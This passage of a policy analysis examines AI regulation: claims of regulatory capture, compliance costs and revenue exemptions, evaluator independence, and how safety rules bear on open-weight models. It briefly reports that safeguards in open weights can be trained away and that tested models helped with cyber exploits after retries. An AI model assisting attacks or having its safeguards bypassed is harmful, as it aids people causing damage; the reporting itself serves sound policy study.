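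Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a large firm makes 100 units for $10 each and sells them for $12 each, for a profit of $200. A new rule adds $1 to its unit cost and $3 to the unit cost of its smaller rivals. The rivals cut back and the price rises to $14. Even if the large firm sells only 95 units, its profit rises to $285. It can gain without bankrupting its rivals, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

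Il Foglio applies this to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already accepted them, so a law requiring everyone to accept them would raise its rivals' costs but not its own. That is true, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would gain an advantage. A company that has voluntarily taken on a cost may want its rivals to bear it too so that it is no longer at a disadvantage. It gains an advantage only if the requirement burdens its rivals more than it burdens the company itself.

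In Bruce Yandle's essay on bootleggers and Baptists, both groups wanted bars closed on Sundays, and neither had to deceive the other about why. An alliance of this kind therefore doesn't show whether a law is good, but self-interest may show in the law's details. In 1977, for example, environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both supported changes to the Clean Air Act. The resulting rules required new power plants to install equipment to remove sulphur even if they burned cleaner western coal, which took away much of the reason to buy it. In AI rules, a comparable sign of self-interest would be a requirement that burdens rivals without making anyone safer.

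### How much influence the labs have

For *Examining Regulatory Capture in AI Governance*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. But the experts mostly feared weak regulation, or none at all.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin, lists 27 methods of capture, including lobbying, the exchange of staff between companies and government, and standard-setting by a consortium that leaves out other interested parties. The researchers found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves to test the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea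 and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their labels they agreed completely on 21 articles and not at all on 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports, so the results depend heavily on who chose the articles. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture takes place. The justification they found most often, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for weaker rules. The catalogue is therefore evidence that AI companies try to shape regulation, but little evidence that they do it by asking for strict rules.

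The labs have an advantage that money alone can't buy, because they know how their unreleased models behave and officials depend on them to find out. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this gap in knowledge, together with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely. A standards body would make the advantage more valuable because, as AI Central notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can clear it. For example, a lab whose model scores 62 on a test could argue in good faith for a pass mark of 60, knowing that a rival's model scores only 58.

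But other powerful groups are also involved. Meta and Nvidia oppose much of what Amodei wants. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 accused others of seeking a cartel, thus has a lobby of his own. Gomez isn't excluded either. In June he took part in talks at the G7, where he said that leaders and AI executives largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards, according to Fortune (2026). The leading labs will very probably influence the rules, but their critics have not shown that the labs will control them.

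### Who would pay more

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complex rules, while a ten-person start-up can't. Townhall makes the same point about audits, calling them fixed costs that a large company absorbs easily. Neither gives a figure for these costs.

Suppose complying with a new law costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 20 percent for a firm with $100 million, which could easily exceed the smaller firm's profit. Now suppose the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

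| Annual revenue | Compliance cost without an exemption | Compliance cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | 0 |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0 |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The exemption spares the start-up completely, but the firm that earns $510 million still pays almost 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. If a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it has to earn another $100 million in revenue to recover the cost of crossing the threshold. So the exemption moves the barrier from entry to growth, where it affects the companies with the best chance of challenging the leaders.

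In the one case with a real price, Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture an average of $200 million a year to evaluate it. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July, so the contract costs about 0.3 percent of revenue. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the same contract would cost 20 percent. A smaller lab would presumably need fewer evaluators, but it would still have to give them access, protect its secrets and answer their questions.

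In August 2026 Amodei replied to the charge of capture in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. His main example was California's SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption. The heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only above that level. But a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must still publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These duties are much lighter, so his reply is mostly right for start-ups.

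The American Conservative compares the "frontier" threshold to one in a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope proposed that trade associations keep prices up with government help, and he limited the plan to firms with at least 50 employees. The example shows that a plan can spare small firms and still be a cartel of large ones. But it is weak evidence that a threshold fails to protect newcomers, because Swope's plan harmed customers by raising prices and would have done so whether or not small firms had to join.

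More seriously, a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion before it had sold anything. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company even if it built the most dangerous model in the world. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but it would also cover a struggling newcomer that had just reached the frontier.

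Amodei favours something closer to the capability threshold for testing. In his reply, he said that Anthropic had asked the government for stricter tests of frontier models than of those behind the frontier, which would favour challengers. If that design survives, it would address David Sacks's complaint, quoted in Townhall, that the labs want evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". A challenger would then face the strictest tests only once it had become a serious rival, but at that point it might have much less revenue than the leaders to pay for them.

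The claim that shared rules would burden outsiders more holds for any fixed cost without an exemption. With a well-designed exemption, it holds mainly for mid-sized companies that are too large to qualify. It also holds for duties that only a developer with private weights could meet, because open-source developers couldn't comply however much they spent.

### Do outsiders leave?

Higher costs don't necessarily push anyone out of a market. The best evidence on this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Two studies measured how competition changed in the markets it affected.

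In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with technology for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly because suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

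*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and co-authors, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and why developers make them, the paper estimated that the law would reduce users' total benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. Because the law covered every app with European users, the study had to rely largely on comparing the market before and after, so other changes during those years could explain part of the fall.

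Both studies support the premise that outsiders leave, but they examine the GDPR, which is very different from a law for frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, including solo app developers, and makes only limited concessions to small firms. A frontier AI law with a high threshold might cover a dozen companies. If a company spends $1 billion to train a model, $20 million in compliance costs adds only 2 percent, so the cost of chips would keep out far more newcomers than the cost of compliance.

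Pre-release approval is a bigger danger than paperwork. In August, Sacks called the plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that it would "become pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Waiting for approval would hurt small companies most, because a large lab can sell its older models in the meantime, whereas a start-up with one product and a year's cash might not survive. The history of drug regulation supports this. L. G. Thomas, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), found that federal drug regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of small American firms, while large ones gained more from weaker competition than they lost.

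The critics fear different things. Sacks dislikes the FINRA plan because he thinks it would create a government agency, and he called the word "self" in self-regulation "a total fig leaf". Gomez fears private control and praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation, as Karadeglia and Lord reported. Either a government agency or private control could entrench the labs, but the remedy for too much private control is more public control, which Sacks opposes.

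Pacing could have the opposite effect of an approval queue. Amodei argued in his August reply that slowing the very best models while letting everyone else catch up would hurt the frontier labs and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones and claims that the gap will close unless the government keeps it open. On those figures, Amodei's version of pacing would close it faster. If a rule delayed each new generation of the leaders' models by 60 days, a rival four months behind would catch up after two generations.

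But once the rival caught up, it would have to wait too. A rule that binds whoever is at the frontier lets challengers reach the frontier but makes it harder for them to pass the leaders. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the present leaders cut their spending without fear of hungrier competitors overtaking them. That would benefit a company like Anthropic, even though the leaders would have to share the market with more rivals. So the third premise holds for an approval queue or a broad law like the GDPR, but is doubtful for the kind of pacing Amodei described.

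### Gomez's two precedents

In an essay on the Cohere blog, Aidan Gomez bases his cartel charge on the history of credit rating agencies. In 1975, he writes, the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It gave official status to three agencies and published no criteria for others to qualify. Gomez calls the agencies "government-blessed outside evaluators" and notes that bond issuers paid them. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three with official status. They then gave their highest rating to securities based on risky American mortgages and, in his telling, nearly brought down the world economy.

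This is broadly accurate. The three were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The Commission admitted four more agencies between 1982 and the early 1990s, but mergers had absorbed them all by the end of 2000. Egan-Jones (2026), founded in 1995, has the official status today but received it only in 2007, after Congress had forced the Commission to open up the process. The ratings also proved badly wrong. A federal inquiry later found that agencies had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006.

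It is less clear that a lack of competition caused the bad ratings. GlobalCapital emphasises that new kinds of security looked sound on paper because mortgages had performed well in the past, and that nobody raised the alarm when lenders cut corners. More competition might have made the ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch won business from the two market leaders, the leaders' ratings of company bonds rose and became worse at predicting defaults. When the company being rated chooses and pays the agency, a new agency can win customers by giving generous ratings.

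The barrier also protected the agencies, not the companies whose bonds they rated, so the case is a better warning about METR, Accenture or a future standards body than about labs writing rules for their rivals. A government that recognises AI evaluators should publish the conditions for recognition, though that alone wouldn't make the evaluations honest.

Gomez's other precedent is a European antitrust exemption for car sales that took effect in 1985. He writes that manufacturers lobbied for a sweeping waiver, arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. The regulation did accept that cars need expert maintenance, and it let manufacturers choose their dealers, assign them territories and forbid them to supply independent resellers.

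But the exemption covered agreements between a manufacturer and its own dealers. It did not allow Volkswagen and BMW to agree on how fast to improve their cars, which would be the equivalent of a pacing agreement. Gomez's example is therefore poor evidence of what happens when governments let competitors coordinate.

Such a permission can be hard to contain. In 1998 the European Commission fined Volkswagen 102 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for stopping its Italian dealers from selling to German and Austrian customers who wanted lower prices. A court later reduced the fine to €90 million. Volkswagen had gone further than the exemption allowed, but it did so through the closed dealer network that the exemption had given it. In 2002, 17 years after the exemption took effect, the Commission replaced it with stricter rules that gave independent garages better access to technical information.

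### How independent are the evaluators?

The rating agencies' worst weakness was that they depended on the companies they rated. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) sees the same weakness in embedded evaluators. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company.

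Critics have made this charge against METR in particular. Sacks calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, writes that METR is understaffed and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR takes no money from labs, only free computing credits and access to models. This policy addresses concerns about direct payment but not about future jobs. It also can't resolve Gyges's point about authority, because a lab can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it chooses.

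Anthropic pays Accenture $200 million a year, but that being only about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue may not make Accenture independent. Karpf likens embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered enormously to the office that handled it, and the people in that office made the decisions.

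Karpf concludes that monitoring fails without government enforcement. Enron is an awkward example, because the law already required it to be audited but had not kept the auditor independent of its client. After the scandal, Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a client's top finance jobs. Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, which would address Gyges's objection about evaluators being thrown out. Rules about pay and later employment would be needed to address the rest of Gyges's objection.

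An evaluator that treats one lab's rivals more harshly poses a greater risk of entrenchment than one that is lenient toward a paying client. Leniency makes everyone less safe, but it doesn't by itself exclude a newcomer. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic could exclude Cohere if it had the power to delay Cohere's next model. Nobody has shown that METR or Accenture has treated a lab's competitor unfairly, and neither yet has the power to stop a release. If the government gave them that power, a rejected developer would need a right to appeal to someone other than the evaluator.

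### Is the safety worth the cost?

The rules could be worth having even if the labs influence them and medium-sized rivals end up paying more. A critic has to show that the lost competition matters more than the added safety, or that another policy would provide much the same safety with less harm to competition.

Critics most often suggest product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Townhall argues that liability grows with what a product does, whereas an audit costs the same whatever the risk. Liability would therefore be fairer to a small company with a harmless model. Europe is adding strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, while keeping the duties in the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the strict liability rules begin to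 apply on 9 December 2026.

Liability can also favour large firms. The insurers AIG and W. R. Berkley have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from the liability cover they sell, according to Egan-Jones. A company worth a trillion dollars could survive without insurance, but banks might refuse to buy from an uninsured start-up. If the start-up operated uninsured anyway, it would have less to lose in court than a large lab, and so less reason to be careful.

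The fourth premise therefore fails if it means that liability could replace rules made in advance, but it is more persuasive against particular rules. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious accidents cost relatively little, and a newcomer can do both. Annual audits are expensive, but the state could pay for them or set fees by revenue. An approval process with no deadline is the hardest to defend, because it harms small companies most and a regulator could examine a model just as carefully with a time limit.

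Whether greater safety would justify less competition depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can settle by studying markets. If the risk is tiny, even a small loss of competition is too much. If it is as high as Amodei fears, having fewer companies at the frontier might be acceptable, and in Gan's model it would even be somewhat safer. Gomez accepts that AI is dangerous, so he can't dismiss the safety benefit as Trump does. His objection is strongest where the leading labs help set a pass mark that their own models already meet, and where a company that fails can't appeal to anyone else.

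## Why safety rules weigh differently on open-weight models

A company with enough money can comply with most safety rules, but it can't recall a model once other people have downloaded the weights. A rule can therefore exclude open-weight developers without mentioning them, by requiring something that only works while the weights are private.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI describes the benefits of open-weight models, which people can run privately, adapt, and build on without worrying that the provider will change or retire them. But it warns that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose several of the controls that closed labs rely on.

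### Duties that assume control

An open-weight developer can filter requests and ban abusers on its own service but not on anyone else's computer, so it cannot comply with a duty to monitor all use. Hosting companies could do some of the monitoring. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that running it takes at least eight top-end chips, while one recommended set-up uses 64 or more. Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a host that could watch for misuse, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips and run the model itself.

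A developer can withdraw an open-weight model only before it releases the weights. Afterwards it can take down the download page, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few weeks, fix any problems that arise, and only then post the weights. During those weeks, a regulator's order to withdraw the model would still work.

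Developers can post a corrected version of an open-weight model after release, but this only partly works as a patch. People install security patches for ordinary software because the flaws endanger them, but someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Safeguards built in before release may not last either. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Its testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after a few more attempts. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's account of a joint British and American test.

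An open-weight developer can protect its weights from theft before release, and it has good reason to, because its tests may show that it shouldn't publish them at all. After release, anyone can download the weights, so protecting them serves no purpose. A rule that requires this protection could make publication itself a violation unless the duty ends at release.

Developers can report incidents at any time, but they find out less once the weights are public. Their own staff see the failures before release, but afterwards they depend on victims, researchers and hosts to tell them. They can therefore manage a duty to report what they learn, but a duty to detect every incident would require them to monitor how others use the model.

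The hardest duty is to answer for versions that other people have modified. A developer can try some harmful modifications itself before release. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one further on biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. But a developer can't test every change that others will make, especially with methods not yet invented. It can comply before release if the law holds it responsible only for changes it could have foreseen. If it must answer for every change, it can never be sure of complying, and a cautious company would not publish.

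Government review has so far focused more on closed models than on open ones. In August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### One release under Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), proposed to lawmakers in June, does not mention open-weight release, so it is a good example of how general rules might apply to such releases. Suppose a company that earns $600 million a year from AI has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations and wants to publish the weights.

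The framework covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This company is covered, but some of the best-known open-weight models would have fallen below the training threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, a little over half the threshold. The original GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, yet it scores only 126 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold, which would cover more open-weight models, may eventually make sense.

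Next, the company must test its model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It must also publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates these risks. It can do both before release. It may also need a system card, which describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. The framework requires a system card for general release if the model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable earlier model. The second condition would often apply to an open release, since users can remove safeguards that the company's own service keeps in place.

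The company must also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model it "serves externally", a phrase that fits a paid service better than a download. A company that only posts weights could argue that the report need not cover its most widely used model, though Anthropic presumably did not intend that.

At least one independent evaluator must review the latest risk report and publish an opinion on it. Open weights make part of this work easier, because anyone can keep testing the model without the company's permission. But the company can't show the evaluator that filters will stop misuse on other people's machines.

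That matters when a government agency decides whether to act. One ground for action is an assessment that a company's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their active safeguards. Two companies might have models that are equally good at helping someone design a virus. One keeps its model closed and filters users' requests, so its evaluator judges the remaining risk to be small. The other releases its model's weights, which lets users run it without a filter, so its evaluator judges the risk to be significant. Only the second company has violated the rules. This is consistent with the framework's instruction to hold equally capable models to the same standards, because the agency has judged both models by the risk that remains after safeguards.

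A safety rule that weighs more heavily on open-weight models may be justified if the published model really is more likely to help someone start an epidemic, because the rule then reflects a real difference in risk. In a July statement on open weights, Anthropic argued for testing whether open models are riskier instead of deciding in advance. It wants tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. It also pointed to research on training methods that could make open-weight models safer. A company that could show its model was harmless even without safeguards would be free to publish it.

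A mistake would hurt the open-weight company more, however. The agency could fine either company, stop it from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation, and in extreme cases order it to restrict a model already in use. A closed lab can correct a violation by adding a filter, but the open-weight company can't correct copies it no longer holds. Read literally, the rule could therefore bar it from deploying covered models for good after one bad release. The company also couldn't obey an order to restrict the model it had released. A court might well accept another remedy, and Anthropic suggests several protections against overreach, such as making the agency sue before it can impose a penalty and giving developers fast judicial review. But because the agency can't reverse an open release, it has a strong reason to examine the model beforehand, and the power to block releases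 in Amodei's November outline would let it do so.

Publishing the weights on purpose would not count as an incident. The framework's list of critical safety incidents includes "unauthorized" copying of weights, but a company that publishes its weights authorises everyone to copy them. Changes to the weights count only if they are unauthorised, deliberate and malicious. If a stranger strips out the safeguards, that may not be an incident under a licence that allows any modification, but it might be under one that forbids misuse. If catastrophic harm followed, the company would have to report it within 15 days of learning about it. The framework also requires a security programme for model weights and makes no exception for weights that the developer has published, though Anthropic could add one in a single sentence.

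Suppose a university downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data) for medical research. The university falls below the financial thresholds, so the framework imposes no duties on it, even if the fine-tuning accidentally weakens the safeguards. The original company would have to consider that possibility before release, because the framework's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm from deploying a model. If the company had sent the university a copy before release, the university might have had to protect it from theft.

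A small firm that hosts the model for paying customers also has no duties under the framework. It doesn't have to monitor use, although it is better placed to do so than the company that trained the model. But if that company doesn't publish the model because it fears a penalty, the university can't fine-tune it and the firm can't host it. Both could lose more than the company, even though neither would have any compliance costs.

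### California and Europe

California lawmakers ran into these problems in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Early drafts required developers to be able to shut down a model along with its copies and derivatives. Open-source developers feared that this included copies on other people's computers, which they had no way to shut down. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then narrowed the requirement to copies that the developer controls.

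The final bill still held developers responsible for much of what other people did with their models. It required them to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. Responsibility for a modified version passed to the person who modified it only if they did a very large amount of further training, costing more than $10 million. If a university had spent $50,000 on fine-tuning, the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. To defend itself, the developer would have had to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, including by thinking hard enough about what thousands of strangers might do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

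A year later he signed SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this outcome as typical of the American states, where the most demanding bills have failed and modest ones that follow existing industry practice have passed. Under SB 53, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model must publish a report when it releases the weights. But the law has no shutdown requirement and does not hold a developer responsible for every derivative. It also avoids the security problem in Anthropic's framework, because large developers have to explain only how they protect "unreleased" weights. Anthropic has supported such state laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

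The European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts open-source developers from some of its rules. If a company releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask permission.

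This exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would not qualify for the exemption, because its training exceeded that threshold and its licence restricts companies with more than 700 million users.

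Europe's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, deals with published weights more sensibly. A developer's security commitments end when it makes the weights public. A developer also doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, so a strong open-weight release can free closed labs from this duty too. The Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a model, such as the university, as its new provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original computing power, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far less.

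### How far behind open-weight models are

Rules that slow frontier development affect open-weight developers differently from the leading labs, because they give open-weight developers time to catch up.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test favors open models, because one counts as keeping up if it comes out ahead in only 5 percent of simulated comparisons. If it has to score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes hold back their best models.

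AISI compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used Epoch's separate index of cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general scores on 3 December. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

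| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General index, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
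| Raschka, December | General index, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. Epoch's estimate of the general gap has grown slightly from the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk. Some of the variation depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

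Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by more in cyber ability than in general ability. The American testing centre CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. So a regulator who worries mainly about cyberattacks may have more time than the general figures suggest.

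### What happens at half speed

Suppose open-weight models are four months behind, the frontier drops to half its former speed, and the followers keep theirs. Each month the followers make a full month of progress at the old rate while the leaders make half a month's. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes in eight months. More generally, the time to catch up is

L / (v − s)

where L is the lag in months at the old speed, v is the followers' speed and s is the leaders' speed, both as a fraction of the old speed. With Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap closes in six. With six and a half months, the middle of Barry's range for cyber ability, it takes thirteen.

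This assumes that every leader slows down. If Meta carried on at full speed, for example, it would soon be the frontier. This also assumes that the followers have enough chips and money to keep going, and that they were already moving at the same speed as the leaders. Mozilla thinks they were faster. It estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months without any slowdown, or in about five if closed models slowed to half speed. But the lag Epoch has measured since 2023 has not shrunk in the way Mozilla's rates imply.

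The result changes most if followers depend on what the leaders produce. Many train their models partly on the outputs of better ones, so a slower frontier gives them less to learn from. If that cut the followers to three-quarters of their old speed, the four-month gap would take sixteen months to close. If they only copied the leaders four months late, they would never close it. They would continue at full speed for four months, copying the leaders' work from before the slowdown, and then drop to half speed. The difference in capability would then be half as large as before, but they would still be four months behind.

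In its July statement, Anthropic took a position close to this last case, arguing that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or better. If so, pacing threatens the leaders less than the simple calculation suggests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits, which would make sense if closed labs block most cyber requests and so leave little to copy. But whether the followers would catch up in eight months or never depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, and nobody outside the companies knows that.

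If the followers keep their speed, the leaders must either accept being caught or have the limits extended to the followers. Amodei would accept being caught by challengers in general, but he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The best open-weight models are Chinese. If the limits he wants on chips and distillation also brought Chinese developers to half speed, the gap would not close. These measures would apply equally to a Chinese lab that kept its weights secret, but at present they would affect closed labs' strongest open-weight competitors.

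A legal speed limit would be hard to extend to open-weight developers. Congress can bind Amazon, whose Ergo is about six months behind, much more easily than it can bind Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. If the limit applied to every large developer, not just those at the frontier, it would slow Amazon, which is further behind, and leave Moonshot free to keep publishing. American companies could then download Kimi. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with mandatory safety testing, which it says would have to be global and include China to be effective.

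In November, Amodei proposed a wait before a new model may help build its successors. It too would work only if the developer keeps control of the model. During the wait, a closed lab can sell access to the model while keeping it out of its own research. But once an open-weight developer publishes the weights, any other lab can use the model for AI development, so the government would have to delay publication to make the wait effective. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and a 90-day wait would have put it 265 days behind. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would not affect Amazon until the company caught up, which would take about a year with the leaders at half speed.

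## Whether capable models should be published

A rule that delays or blocks the publication of a model's weights makes sense only if publication would do harm that keeping them private would prevent. Supporters of such rules argue that nobody can recall published weights and that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. They also argue that some models can help people cause mass harm, or soon will, and that fewer people would succeed if the weights stayed private. If these four premises hold for a model, and the harm would outweigh the benefits of publication, its developer should not publish the weights.

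Nobody seriously disputes the premise that released weights cannot be recalled. Even the companies that campaigned for open weights in July 2026 wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They and their opponents disagree about how much each of the other premises proves.

### How the argument reached Washington

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and co-authors argued that openness had brought large net benefits so far, but that the risks of some highly capable models in the near future might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They thought developers should not publish such models, at least at first.

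That July, Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, disagrees with Amodei but sums up his reasoning in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026): once the weights are public, nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access.

These warnings were mostly about models that did not exist yet. A year later, Seger and 17 other experts jointly concluded that there was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published a model it clearly should have withheld. They expected open and closed models to coexist and supported restrictions on only a few models, mainly future ones (Bateman, Baer et al., *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, 2024).

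On 16 July 2026, Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that senior officials had been debating sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The White House's science policy director accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to changes in its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

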